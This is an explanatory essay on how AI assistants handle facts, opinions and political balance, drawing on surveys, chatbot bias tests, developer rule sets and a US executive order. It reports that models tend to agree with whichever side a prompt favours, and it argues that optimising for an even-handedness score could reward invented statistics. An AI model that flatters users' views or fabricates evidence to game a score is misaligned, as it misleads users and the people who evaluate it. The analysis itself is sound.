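The assistant can also state a finding more broadly than the evidence allows. Suppose a study finds that murders did not rise in one state in the five years after it abolished the death penalty. The claim "The death penalty doesn't deter murder" is far broader than that finding. It is verifiable in principle whether the death penalty deters murder, but in 2012 the US National Research Council concluded that the existing studies did not show whether it does.

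### How well people tell the difference

These errors would matter less if readers reliably recognised opinions. For Pew Research Center's *Distinguishing Between Factual and Opinion Statements in the News*, 5,035 American adults sorted statements into factual and opinion in February and March 2018. Pew called a statement factual if objective evidence could prove or disprove it, so a false statement could count as factual.

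The five factual statements included the claims that Barack Obama was born in the United States and that American health care costs per person are the highest in the developed world. The five opinions included the claims that democracy is the greatest form of government and that a $15 federal minimum wage is essential for the health of the economy.

The Benton Institute's *Distinguishing Between Factual and Opinion Statements in the News* found that most people correctly classified at least three of five factual statements and at least three of five opinions. Guessing would achieve that half the time for each set. Only 26 percent got all five factual statements right, and 35 percent all five opinions. Guessing would get all five right about 3 percent of the time, so people weren't simply guessing, but in each set most made at least one mistake.

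Many of the mistakes followed party lines. Among Democrats, 89 percent recognised the claim about Obama's birthplace as factual, compared with 63 percent of Republicans. On the minimum wage, 37 percent of Democrats mistook the opinion for a factual statement, compared with 17 percent of Republicans. The minimum-wage statement is an imperfect test because economists could check parts of it once someone had defined "a healthy economy", so a few of those Democrats may have had a reasonable point.

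Mettler and Mondak (2024), in *Fact-opinion differentiation*, separated Americans' partisan mistakes from unsystematic ones and found that the two kinds together were more common than correct answers. People who knew more about politics did better. But the more strongly people disliked the other party, the more they tended to see their own side's statements as facts and the other side's as opinions. *That's just, like, your opinion*, a survey in ten European countries, also found that people had considerable difficulty classifying six statements about the European Union.

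In the University of Illinois' *Study* (2024), Mondak worries that people will "agree to disagree" even about indisputable facts. He told Dahl (2024) that those who provide information should distinguish fact from opinion more starkly.

That advice applies to assistants too. A user who already opposes the death penalty may read "this barbaric practice" as another fact. A user who supports it will probably notice the word "barbaric" and may then dismiss accurate execution figures in the same answer as propaganda. This is an inference, since neither survey tested an assistant's answers. But the participants had to classify sentences on their own, whereas an assistant can say which of its sentences are judgements.

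### Tests of political answers

In June 2026 the Washington Post asked six models political questions and recorded whether each answer gave left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that 80 percent of the answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 contained only left-leaning arguments, compared with 70 percent for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 43 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 40 percent for Grok 4.3. Even Arya, which the right-wing platform Gab says it built on "conservative principles", gave only left-leaning arguments in 50 percent of its answers. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides in 93 percent of its answers.

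GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek both gave answers against the death penalty, which a majority of Americans have supported for decades. An answer that omits the majority's reasons is clearly one-sided, even though majority support doesn't make the death penalty right.

The Post also told the models to write no more than 30 words, and few people could present both sides of the death penalty debate in that space. So the 80 percent figure doesn't reliably show how often GPT-5.5 gives one-sided answers at its usual length. But the limit can't fully explain the one-sided answers, because Gemini included both sides under the same instructions.

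Some of the one-sided answers were also defensible. When the Post asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory, only Gemini offered an argument in favour, that conquest could strengthen the American economy. The Post counted this as balance, but an assistant that rejects wars of conquest outright is no more at fault than one that says slavery was wrong. The Decoder adds that some of the right-leaning positions conflict with scientific consensus. So the Post's percentages include both opinions stated as facts and justified refusals to give a weak view equal space.

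A second study seems to show that models almost never decline to take a position. In *Confirming Our Biases?*, Adas, Tsvilodub and colleagues (2026) gave six models 160 prompts on ten topics, ranging from abortion and the Second World War to gravity, and collected 14,400 answers. In a typical prompt, the user says she personally believes abortion is totally justified and asks whether it is. The share of answers that avoided a plain yes or no never exceeded 11 percent and was usually zero.

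But every prompt also said "Answer Yes or No", so a model that took a side was following instructions. The scoring also hid moderate views. Someone who thinks abortion is justified in some cases would answer no both when asked if it is totally justified and when asked if it is totally unjustified. Adas and colleagues counted both answers as taking a side. Their low figure mainly shows that users can get a verdict by demanding one, and is weak evidence of how often assistants take a side without being told to.

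Their more informative results come from prompts that asked the model to focus on reasons supporting the user's belief, or on reasons against it. Depending on the model, 59 to 84 percent of the yes-or-no answers matched the side the prompt favoured. Merely stating a belief had much less effect. On topics such as abortion, the models' explanations also tended to give only arguments for the answer already chosen, although Adas and colleagues illustrate this with examples rather than counting it. A user who gets a confident verdict on abortion this way may not realise that changing a word in her request could have produced the opposite one.

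### What people think of balanced answers

*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests, on a large scale, Stray's proposal to aim for equal approval from opposing sides. It covers 20 American policy disputes that depend on values, including abortion, the death penalty and a $15 minimum wage, with ten questions on each. Nearly all the questions came from Reddit, and their wording ranged from neutral to strongly partisan.

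Five models answered every question in their usual way. GPT-5.4 also wrote a one-sided answer for each side and a balanced answer. The balanced answer gave each side a short paragraph and ended with a sentence acknowledging reasonable disagreement. A total of 7,434 Americans gave their own positions on four of the issues and rated one answer on each, without knowing which model had written it. The scores below show how strongly people agreed that they approved of the answer, from 0 (strongly disagree) to 1 (strongly agree).

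| Answer | Approval on the conservative side | Approval on the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT, usual | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Claude, usual | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini, usual | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Llama, usual | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Grok, usual | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| GPT, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |

People preferred answers that agreed with them, but including their opponents' arguments lowered their approval by only about 0.06 points and hardly changed how fair they rated the answer. Grok's usual answers were about as even-handed as the balanced ones, but both sides liked them less. Including the other side lowered approval more on some issues. Conservatives' approval fell by 26 percent on abortion, and liberals' fell by 14 percent on moving money from the police to social services.

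Three participants reacted partly to how directly an answer took a side, but they wanted different things. One thought Claude seemed biased because it had called the opposing view on birthright citizenship "deeply difficult to defend". Another was pleased that Grok had answered a question about gun control without trying to "sugar-coat it". A third rejected a balanced answer on school vouchers because "There are not two sides of this coin".

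People on both sides could approve of an answer that omits a fact awkward for both, so their approval doesn't show that the answer is accurate. Stray and colleagues avoided purely factual questions for this study. They expect readers would object to misleading arguments from the other side, but they haven't tested whether this makes answers more accurate.

### Science summaries that go too far

Overstated findings have less to do with politics. In 2025 Peters and Chin-Yee, in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the abstracts and articles they summarised. They looked for three changes that broaden a conclusion:

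- A result about a stated number of people becomes a claim about a whole group, as when "75 percent of the patients improved" turns into "patients improve".
- A past-tense result about one sample moves into the present tense.
- A description becomes advice, as when "OCD patients benefit from CBT" (cognitive behavioural therapy) turns into a recommendation that they should have it.

The last change adds a value judgement to the finding, because whether to recommend a treatment also depends on its costs, its risks and the alternatives.

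Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained at least one of these broad conclusions, compared with 89 of Llama 3.3's summaries of the same abstracts. Prompting models to avoid inaccuracies does not reliably prevent them. That instruction raised Llama's count to 93, ChatGPT-4o's from 65 to 80, and DeepSeek's from 46 to 87, although it lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 31 to 24.

Some of this might be unavoidable in any short summary, so Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models with experts who summarise medical research for NEJM Journal Watch. The odds that a summary contained a broad conclusion were nearly five times higher for the models.

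The measure is strict because it counts changing "the drug reduced pain" to "the drug reduces pain" as an overgeneralisation even if the trial was excellent. Peters and Chin-Yee did not judge whether the broader claims were justified. The newest models they tested date from early 2025. Still, a patient who reads that a drug "reduces pain" can't tell if the original sentence was about 60 people in one hospital.

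### Ranking presidents on antisemitism

In June 2025 the conservative advocacy group MRC Free Speech America (2025) asked six chatbots to rank the last five presidents from best to worst on antisemitism. Gemini, ChatGPT and Meta AI put Donald Trump last. Grok and DeepSeek put him first, and Microsoft's Copilot refused to answer.

About two weeks later Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's attorney general, sent letters to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta, demanding internal records and suggesting that the companies might have broken the state's consumer-protection law. His office's press release, *Attorney General Bailey Fights To Expose Big Tech Censorship Of President Trump*, called the request for a ranking a "straightforward historical question" and the chatbots' responses "factually inaccurate". As evidence, Bailey pointed out that Trump moved the American embassy to Jerusalem, signed the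 Abraham Accords between Israel and several Arab states, and has Jewish family members.

The ranking fails the verifiability test because the question didn't specify a measure. MRC Free Speech America mentions one possible measure, the Anti-Defamation League's count of antisemitic incidents, which rose from 2,026 in 2020 to 9,354 in 2024. That rise would count against Joe Biden, but it reflects what happened while he was president rather than what he did, and the period includes the war that followed Hamas's attack on Israel in October 2023. Trump would do well on policy towards Israel, though people dispute whether that is a good measure of opposition to antisemitism, and worse on public remarks. No evidence can show how much an embassy move should offset an offensive remark, so the overall order is a value judgement.

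A ranking can still be useful if it discloses its basis, as an opinion should. Gemini cited Trump's remark that there were "very fine people on both sides" after a white-nationalist rally in Charlottesville in 2017. Grok and DeepSeek cited the embassy and the Abraham Accords. Meta AI's basis was much weaker. It put Biden first while saying it had found no direct information on his stance. It put Trump last after citing his threat to Harvard's tax status over alleged antisemitism, which seems to be a reason to rank him higher. In the passages that MRC Free Speech America quotes, no chatbot explains how it weighed a president's words against his policies.

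Most of the facts behind the rankings are easy to verify, and an assistant can state them plainly. Trump moved the embassy, dined with Nick Fuentes, a white nationalist, called some bankers "shylocks", and accused Jews who vote for Democrats of disloyalty. According to The Forward's *After AI chatbots rank Trump low on antisemitism*, ChatGPT cited the last three when the Jewish Telegraphic Agency asked it for a ranking after the letters.

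An assistant needs to take more care with Trump's remarks about Charlottesville. He said there were "very fine people on both sides", but he also said that neo-Nazis and white nationalists "should be condemned totally". ChatGPT wrote that he had "downplayed or equivocated", while MRC Free Speech America calls the accusation a hoax. Both are characterisations, and a user needs to see both of Trump's remarks to judge them.

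Bailey's facts were also true, but they don't contradict the ranking. Someone could accept all of them and still rank Trump last if she cares more about what a president says about Jews at home than about where he puts an embassy. Bailey treated his own weighing of the record as objective fact, which is the error he should have accused the chatbots of making.

His letter to Microsoft also contained an ordinary factual mistake. Bailey (2025) told the company that Copilot was one of the three chatbots that had rated Trump "dead last", but in the test the letter cites, Copilot was the one that refused.

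Part of Bailey's complaint was reasonable. He asked in his letter whether Microsoft ever designed its algorithms to treat people differently because of their politics, a question that internal records could answer. A numbered list from a chatbot also implies that a correct order exists. But Bailey objected only to ranking Trump last, although Grok and DeepSeek had made the same kind of judgement when they ranked him first.

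The free-speech group FIRE reports in *Why we shouldn't let the government hit mute on AI speech* that no lawsuit followed, and objects that Bailey was trying to treat political speech as consumer fraud. The law professor Genevieve Lakier made a similar point in Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump*. She said that an official who can enforce consumer law is not allowed to threaten a company with it to change how its product ranks the president.

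An assistant could have answered the question without either refusing or declaring a winner:

*"There's no agreed way to rank presidents on this. If you judge by policy towards Israel, the embassy move and the Abraham Accords put Trump near the top. If you judge by public remarks and the company a president keeps, his dinner with Nick Fuentes counts heavily against him. Which matters more to you?"*

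It would need to cover the other four presidents in the same way, since the user asked about all five.

### Should an assistant keep its verdicts to itself?

Copilot avoided stating an opinion as fact, but it also didn't help the user, which is the usual complaint about assistants that withhold judgement. People often ask for a verdict because they are stuck, and a list of considerations they already know can feel like an evasion. The assistant may also not be fully honest, since the facts it selects can reveal a preference it claims not to have.

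A more political complaint is that an assistant favours the status quo if it always leaves contested questions undecided. An existing law stays in force whether or not anyone is persuaded of its merits, while reformers have to change people's minds. Stray and colleagues discuss a related argument from the legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon, that treating unequal groups in formally equal ways reproduces the inequality.

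They reply that equal approval gives a small group as much weight as a large one, which should help minorities. They add that openly favouring one side would drive the other towards separate sources of information, making every other dispute harder to resolve, and that people disagree about which side has the power.

The reply about minorities is the weakest, because the "sides" in the study are people who share an opinion, and a small side can be very powerful. Opponents of higher taxes on the wealthy may be outnumbered, but they include many wealthy people. The worry about separate sources has better support. In the study, approval fell below 0.5 when an answer argued only the opposing side, and people who approved of an answer were also more willing to use the model again.

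An assistant with opinions might not side with the reformers, although the status-quo complaint also assumes that it would. A developer whose staff were happy with existing arrangements could produce an assistant that defended those arrangements to everyone who asked.

The best reason for restraint is the number of people an assistant talks to. Stray and colleagues cite experiments in which conversations with language models changed people's political attitudes, in one case without anyone intending to persuade them. If 20 million people ask one assistant about the death penalty and its verdict changes the mind of one in a hundred, it moves 200,000 people in the same direction. Newspaper columnists influence people too, but they disagree with one another, and their readers usually know where they stand. A developer could also reverse the assistant's verdict in an update without most users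 noticing.

This is a reason to hold back verdicts on contested values, but not facts, because a misleading omission reaches just as many people.

An assistant that shows this restraint can still say a lot plainly. If the user asking about the death penalty says it would save her state money, the assistant can tell her that capital cases usually cost more than those that end in life imprisonment. If she says that no benefit could justify the risk of executing an innocent person, it can tell her that American courts have sentenced innocent people to death, and that by her own standard she should favour abolition. A user who accepts a small risk would get the same facts and could reach a different conclusion.

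## What developers and governments tell assistants to do

Companies that build assistants have written rules about when an assistant should state a claim plainly and when it should withhold judgment. Since 2025 the US government has also had rules for the models it buys. The companies and the government all want accurate, even-handed answers, but their rules differ on which questions call for balance and on who may change an assistant's default behavior.

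### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's rules are in its Model Spec, a public description of how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI released the latest version on 29 October 2026 (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). The company dropped most of its detailed advice on style but kept objectivity as a strong default, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Users and developers can ask for a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't assume they want one just because it thinks they would like to hear it. The blogger Mowshowitz compared the new version with the old in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and found them similar in philosophy and practice.

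In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) divided questions into three kinds:

- On factual questions, such as whether the Earth is flat, the assistant should emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support.
- On matters of taste, such as anchovy ice cream, it should chat and respect the user's preference.
- On moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, it should generally describe laws, social norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance.

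OpenAI made an exception to the third rule for "fundamental human rights violations". If a user asks whether genocide is justified or slavery should be legal, the assistant should clearly state that these are wrong, though it can still discuss them. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) had said that no idea was inherently off limits for discussion.

The exception gives the right answer on slavery, but it depends on the topic rather than on how good the arguments are. It is hard to apply elsewhere because people on both sides of a moral dispute often appeal to human rights. Opponents of abortion say that it violates a fetus's right to life, and supporters say that banning it violates a woman's rights. A model can't tell from the phrase "human rights violations" whether to take a side on abortion. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the 2026 version are too obvious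 to teach the model what to do in hard cases. The same complaint applies to the examples of slavery and the flat Earth.

Open questions also fit awkwardly into the three kinds. Whether a $15 minimum wage would reduce employment is a factual question, but the evidence doesn't yet favour one answer strongly enough for the assistant to emphasise it. Another of OpenAI's rules is more useful here. It tells the assistant to present the strongest arguments for each perspective on a topic that has several, and to give them attention in proportion to "their level of acceptance and evidential support". This resembles Wikipedia's due weight, except that it combines two measures that can conflict, as they once did for the bacterial theory of ulcers. An assistant that gave acceptance much weight would get such cases wrong, especially if it counted the general public's views as well as specialists'.

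OpenAI handled uncertainty better in one of its medical examples. A user gets dizzy and can't see when he stands up too quickly, and asks what is wrong with him. The bad answer is "You have orthostatic hypotension", a drop in blood pressure on standing. In the good answer, the assistant says that dizziness has many possible causes, that this pattern typically results from orthostatic hypotension, and that he should see a doctor if it is severe or keeps happening. OpenAI justified the rule by the need for licensed advice, but the example also shows that an assistant can state the usual cause plainly and must leave the diagnosis open, because it doesn't know this man's blood pressure.

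OpenAI's 2025 rules also told the assistant to avoid subjective terms on controversial topics unless it was quoting or citing someone, which would rule out "this barbaric practice" in an answer about executions. They told it never to pursue an agenda of its own by concealing relevant facts, omitting viewpoints or refusing to discuss controversial topics. Stray doubts that objectivity is a coherent enough idea to be useful, and points out that an assistant can deceive people using only true facts. OpenAI's ban on selective omission addresses the second problem, but someone still has to decide which facts are relevant, and people who all consider themselves objective tend to disagree about that.

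### Who can switch objectivity off?

OpenAI lets people override some of its rules more easily than others. Nobody can override the strictest safety rules, while a model may adjust its tone in response to a hint. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) places truthfulness and objectivity in between, where only explicit instructions can change them, because they shouldn't "quietly drift based on vibes".

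Suppose a user writes, "As a socialist, I'm wondering whether a higher minimum wage costs jobs." She hasn't asked for a socialist answer, so she should get the same estimates as anyone else. If she asks for the socialist case for a higher wage, the assistant can make it, since she knows she asked for one side's argument.

Developers, the businesses that build products on OpenAI's models, can give the model standing instructions that users don't normally see. OpenAI has promised never to use such instructions to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, including ChatGPT, but that promise doesn't cover other companies' products. Under the 2025 rules, the assistant must not quietly apply hidden instructions in a way that would mislead the user, except for instructions that the developer has explicitly marked as confidential.

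That exemption seems too broad. A campaign group could build a "voter information" assistant and confidentially instruct it to give only the arguments against the death penalty. OpenAI's separate policies on how businesses may use its models might forbid this. But a voter who never asked for a persuasive essay would reasonably take the assistant's answers as an attempt to inform her. A developer that wants one-sided answers should have to tell the people who read them.

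OpenAI has a reasonable motive for giving others so much control. It says that if it trained models to obey instructions according to its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". Its rule on slavery shows that it can't entirely avoid judging morality. But keeping such exceptions narrow limits the damage if the company's staff are wrong.

### Anthropic's constitution

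Other developers also publish such rules. Microsoft released a rulebook in September 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*), and Anthropic published its constitution for Claude in January. Anthropic wants people across the political spectrum to see Claude as fair. It asks Claude to prefer neutral terms to loaded ones, avoid volunteering political opinions, and represent multiple perspectives where "empirical or moral consensus" is lacking.

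Consensus is a more useful dividing line than topic, because it separates man-made warming from carbon taxes even though both are politically charged. How well it works depends on whose consensus counts. Agreement among climate scientists is good evidence about the climate, since they have studied it and would gain by proving one another wrong. Moral questions have no similar group of specialists. If "moral consensus" means agreement among the public, it has the same weakness as the behavioural criterion that Dearden rejected for schools.

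Elsewhere Anthropic comes closer to Dearden's criterion. It links Claude's reticence to questions on which reasonable, informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous, so a heated dispute alone isn't a reason for balance. It adds that even-handedness doesn't excuse false balance, and that Claude should generally say plainly what clear evidence shows, even when some people won't welcome it.

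Anthropic also condemns deliberately vague answers, which it calls epistemic cowardice. It wants Claude to be "diplomatically honest rather than dishonestly diplomatic". Suppose a father asks whether vaccines cause autism and the assistant replies, "This is a sensitive subject on which people hold strong views." The reply is true and gives no opinion, but it avoids a question that has a known answer. The same words would be less objectionable at the start of an answer about abortion, if the assistant went on to explain the views. If it doesn't want to give its own opinion on abortion, it can say so openly, whereas a vague answer that hid this would be dishonest.

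Operators, Anthropic's term for the businesses that deploy Claude, can tell Claude not to give balanced views. A company that trains school debating teams could have Claude argue one side of every motion. But Anthropic forbids operators to have Claude give users false information that could deceive them. Claude could write the company a one-sided speech against the death penalty, but it shouldn't make up the number of innocent people executed. This rule is better at preventing false claims than at preventing a misleading overall impression when users don't know that someone has selected the facts.

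### Two principles for federal contracts

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", in July 2025. It applies to the language models that federal agencies buy, so a company can sell the public an assistant that doesn't comply. The order sets out two principles.

The first, truth-seeking, requires models to be truthful when users want "factual information or analysis". They must put historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is "incomplete or contradictory". This is close to the distinction between settled and open questions. An assistant that followed it would state the current minimum wage plainly and report that studies of a $15 minimum wage have conflicting results. Without the word "reliable", any contradictory web page would be a reason to hedge.

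The second principle, ideological neutrality, requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that don't manipulate their answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless the user's prompt calls for them or the user can readily find out about them. The last exception works somewhat like disclosed basis in defamation law, since it permits a slant that people can see and allow for. But publishing the instructions behind a slant helps only users who read them. A user with one question about a tax form is unlikely to do so, and a sentence disclosing the slant in the answer itself would help her more.

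The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) told agencies how to apply the order in memorandum M-26-04, issued in December 2025. Agencies had until March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures, and must put both principles into their contracts for language models. At a minimum, they have to obtain from each vendor:

1. a policy on acceptable use;
2. a document describing the model, the system or its data;
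3. guidance for the people who will use it;
4. a way for those people to report answers that break the principles.

Under the order, if an agency cancels a contract because the vendor broke these terms and didn't fix the problem, the vendor must pay for removing the model. In March 2026 the General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for much of the government, proposed a standard contract clause that included the two principles.

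Most of OMB's minimum requirements concern documents rather than a model's answers. A vendor could supply all four items for a model that presents settled facts as disputed. Users might expose the problem through the reporting channel, but only if they recognise false balance. Those most likely to recognise it would already know the answer and have little reason to ask.

### Who decides that a question is factual?

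The order doesn't name anyone to decide whether a prompt seeks factual information or touches on ideology. The developer decides first, usually without seeing the particular question, by training the model to treat some subjects as contested. If a user then complains, the agency has to judge whether the answer broke the contract. The agency can end the contract, so its judgement matters most to the vendor.

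Officials can mistake a matter of judgment for a factual question. Missouri's attorney general called a ranking of presidents on antisemitism a "historical question", although the answer depended on how to weigh the presidents' words against their policies. It is just as easy to treat a factual question as ideological under the federal order, which lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the concepts it associates with DEI.

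Suppose an analyst at the Department of Labor asks an assistant whether hiring in the United States is systemically racist. "Systemically racist" is a characterisation, but part of it is factual and can be studied. The economists Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent about 83,000 fictitious job applications to large American companies. Applicants with distinctively Black names were about two percentage points less likely to hear back than comparable applicants with distinctively white names, and a small share of the companies accounted for much of the gap. Whether that pattern counts as "systemic" depends partly on whether the speaker uses the word for any persistent gap or only for one that most employers help to produce.

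The assistant should therefore report the experiment plainly and explain the two uses of the word. An official who thought the order banned the whole subject might count even the experiment's results as ideology. That would be a poor reading, because the truth-seeking principle covers "analysis" as well as facts, and the second principle is aimed at manipulated answers. But a vendor that could lose a large contract has to consider that an official might read the order that way, and it may train its model to say little about discrimination. Users would then get the vagueness that Anthropic condemns.

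### The 2020 election and a third term

Someone might ask a chatbot on a federal website who won the 2020 presidential election or whether a president can have a third term. These two questions show how the principles should work together.

Joe Biden won in 2020, with 306 electoral votes to Trump's 232. States certified the results, some after recounts, and courts rejected attempts to overturn them. The question asks for factual information, so under the first principle the chatbot should say that Biden won. The second principle doesn't require it to add that some people disagree. Neutrality between the parties means applying the same standard of evidence to a Democrat's victory as to a Republican's. If the user asks about fraud, the chatbot can say that investigators found isolated cases, far too few to change the result.

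Enforcement is difficult because federal agencies answer to the president, and Trump has continued to say that the election was rigged. An official who had to decide whether "Biden won" was truthful or partisan would be ruling on a claim the president denies, and the order provides no outside reviewer for such a case. The vendor would know this and might prefer an answer that nobody in the agency could object to, such as "The result of the 2020 election remains a subject of debate." People do still argue about the result, but that answer misleads anyone who wanted to know who won.

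The chatbot should answer the question about a third term more carefully, by saying that Trump can't be elected again. He won in 2016 and 2024, and the Twenty-second Amendment bars anyone from being "elected to the office of the President more than twice".

Some lawyers have argued that because the Twenty-Second Amendment mentions only election, a president who has won twice could return to office another way, for example by becoming vice president and succeeding a president who resigned. The Twelfth Amendment says that nobody "constitutionally ineligible" to be president can be vice president, but no court has decided whether that covers someone barred only from being elected. If a user asks about routes other than election, a chatbot can mention this argument and should say that it is untested.

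A small change of wording could create false balance here. "Legal scholars disagree about whether a president can have a third term" is defensible if it refers to succession, but many readers will take it to mean that scholars disagree about whether Trump can run again. The dissenting comment on the carbon tax in Koehler's experiment similarly failed to address the claim it was meant to dispute.

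Whether the Constitution should limit presidents to two terms is a value judgement, so the second principle fits that question well. Supporters of the limit worry about one person keeping power for too long, and opponents think voters should be free to keep a president they like. The chatbot can give both arguments and still state plainly what the amendment currently says.

### OpenAI's five kinds of bias

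To find out whether models follow rules like these, developers have to score large numbers of answers. OpenAI published a test of political bias in October 2025. It wrote about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with five versions for each topic, ranging from strongly liberal through neutral to strongly conservative. Another model then scored the answers from 0 to 1 on five types of bias:

1. *User invalidation*: the answer dismisses or ridicules the user's political view, beyond disagreeing with its substance.
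2. *User escalation*: the answer repeats and strengthens the user's political position.
3. *Personal political expression*: the model presents political opinions as its own.
4. *Asymmetric coverage*: the answer favours or omits a perspective, although several legitimate ones exist and the user hasn't asked for one side.
5. *Political refusal*: the model declines to discuss a political question without a valid reason under the Model Spec.

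OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models showed about 30 percent less political bias than its earlier models. The GPT-5 models stayed close to objective on neutral prompts but were less objective on emotionally charged ones. Strongly liberal prompts affected them more than strongly conservative ones. OpenAI also estimated from real ChatGPT traffic that less than 0.01 percent of answers showed signs of political bias.

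The 0.01 percent figure is less impressive than it sounds, because most people who use ChatGPT aren't asking about politics. If one answer in a hundred were political, 0.01 percent of all answers would be 1 percent of the political ones. The 30 percent drop is more informative, since OpenAI compared the models on the same prompts. Newer models have since replaced all of them, so the result describes the situation in late 2025.

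OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* defines asymmetric coverage as a problem only where "multiple, legitimate viewpoints exist". A model that says plainly that Biden won in 2020 therefore shouldn't lose points for leaving out the claim that Trump did. But the scoring model has to judge which viewpoints are legitimate, as the assistant did. If both models learned from similar data, they may make the same mistake, and the test would count it as a success.

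The five types of bias also don't include false balance. Suppose an assistant answers a question about the 2020 election with one respectful paragraph on the views of Biden's supporters and another on those of Trump's supporters. It hasn't insulted the user, strengthened her position, offered an opinion, left out a side or refused to answer, so it could score zero for bias without saying who won. A separate test of factual accuracy might catch this, but not if every sentence only reports what somebody believes.

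OpenAI also has a broader test, Model Spec Evals, which uses a small number of scenarios to check as many of the Spec's rules as possible. The company found that newer models complied more often, but said a small part of the improvement came from judging older models by rules written after their release.

In another project, OpenAI asked people to rank four answers to a prompt, and had a model rank the same answers by the Spec. The people and the model agreed about 80 percent of the time. The exceptions included political content and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories, where an assistant most needs to know whether a question is settled. OpenAI cautions that the model was trained on data about human preferences, which may partly explain the agreement. It also concedes that the Spec is open to interpretation in places, such as the rule that a model should generally fulfil requests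 "from any point on the opinion spectrum". People may disagree about which beliefs that rule covers, since someone who sincerely believes that vaccines cause autism would probably place that belief on the spectrum.

### Anthropic's paired prompts

Anthropic's test, published in November 2025, compares a model's responses to two opposing requests. In one pair, the model has to explain why the Democratic approach to health care is better, and then why the Republican approach is. Anthropic used 1,350 such pairs on 150 topics, with tasks ranging from essays to jokes. A version of Claude scored each pair for even-handedness, based on whether both answers were equally thorough, engaged and well supported.

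Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed in 97 percent of pairs, xAI's Grok 4 in 96 percent, Claude Opus 4.1 in 95 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 94 percent. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 89 percent and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66 percent. The top four scores are too close for their order to mean much, particularly since a Claude model did the scoring. The gap between them and Llama is large enough to suggest a real difference in how the models handled these requests.

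Comparing paired answers can reveal a slant that nobody would notice in a single answer. A reader who sees only a competent three-paragraph case for the Republican plan can't know that the same model wrote six enthusiastic paragraphs for the Democratic one. The health-care example is a fair comparison because people's preferences between the two plans depend heavily on their values, and each side has serious arguments.

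Anthropic also recorded how often answers acknowledged opposing perspectives. Opus 4.1 did so in 46 percent of its answers and Sonnet 4.5 in 28 percent. It is hard to say which rate is better without knowing the questions. Mentioning opposing views helps a reader who has just seen one side of a health care debate, but on a settled question it may suggest disagreement where there is almost none.

### When the evidence is one-sided

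Equal treatment is a poor measure if the two sides don't have equally good evidence. Suppose one user asks for an essay arguing that human activity has caused most of the warming since 1950, and another asks for an essay arguing that natural cycles have. An honest assistant can support the first essay with temperature records, satellite measurements and studies that rule out the sun as the main cause. For the second, it has a few discredited papers and some true statements about past changes in climate. Unless it invents evidence, the second essay will be weaker, and the assistant will score lower on a test of whether it supports both sides equally well.

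An assistant can raise that score by making the second essay misleadingly strong or by leaving good evidence out of the first. For example, a test might have 100 pairs, 80 about values and 20 with evidence mostly on one side. An assistant that treats both sides equally on values but respects the evidence on the other 20 could score as low as 80 percent, while one that invents equally convincing statistics for either side could score 100 percent. A developer who trained models to maximise this score would be rewarding made-up statistics.

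Anthropic doesn't rely on this score alone, and it rejects false balance in its guidance. A careful scorer could also recognise that the two essays called for different evidence, but would need to know what the evidence shows, so the test would no longer be a simple comparison of two answers. Stray's standard of equal approval has the same limit.

A better comparison would match claims by the strength of their evidence. A tester could ask whether human activity has caused most of the recent warming, which some conservatives doubt, and whether nuclear power causes far fewer deaths than coal for the same amount of electricity, which some opponents of nuclear power on the left doubt. The evidence strongly supports both claims. If the assistant states one plainly but qualifies the other with "critics argue", it is treating the two political sides differently, and the tester can see that the qualified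 answer needs to change.

The tester could do the same with weak claims that appeal to different parties, and with open questions where each party prefers a different answer. Someone would have to judge the strength of the evidence before running the test, and publish the reasons so that others could challenge them. This would take more work than swapping "Democratic" for "Republican" in a prompt, but it would penalise an assistant that told both sides only what they wanted to hear.

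## Sorting an answer claim by claim

Software can do some of this checking before the user sees an answer. It has to split a draft into single claims, mark the ones that evidence can't settle, retrieve evidence on the rest, judge whether that evidence agrees, and choose the wording. Researchers have mostly tested these steps separately, so we know more about how well each one works than how well they work together.

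Suppose a user asks whether a $15 minimum wage is a good idea, and an assistant drafts this reply:

*"The federal minimum wage is an exploitative $7.25 an hour and hasn't gone up since 2009. Raising it to $15 wouldn't cost jobs, because California's fast-food increase didn't. It would also mean higher pay for the lowest-paid workers, so it's a good idea."*

The draft has only three sentences but makes eight claims that need checking, one of them hidden in the word "because".

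### Splitting the draft

Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, describe Claimify, a Microsoft method for extracting factual claims from long answers. After cutting an answer into sentences, it uses a language model in three stages:

1. The model decides whether a sentence contains anything verifiable, and removes the parts that aren't.
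2. It looks for words or grammar with more than one possible meaning. It picks a meaning only if a group of readers would probably agree on it, and otherwise discards the whole sentence.
3. It splits what is left into claims that make sense on their own, adding implied context in square brackets.

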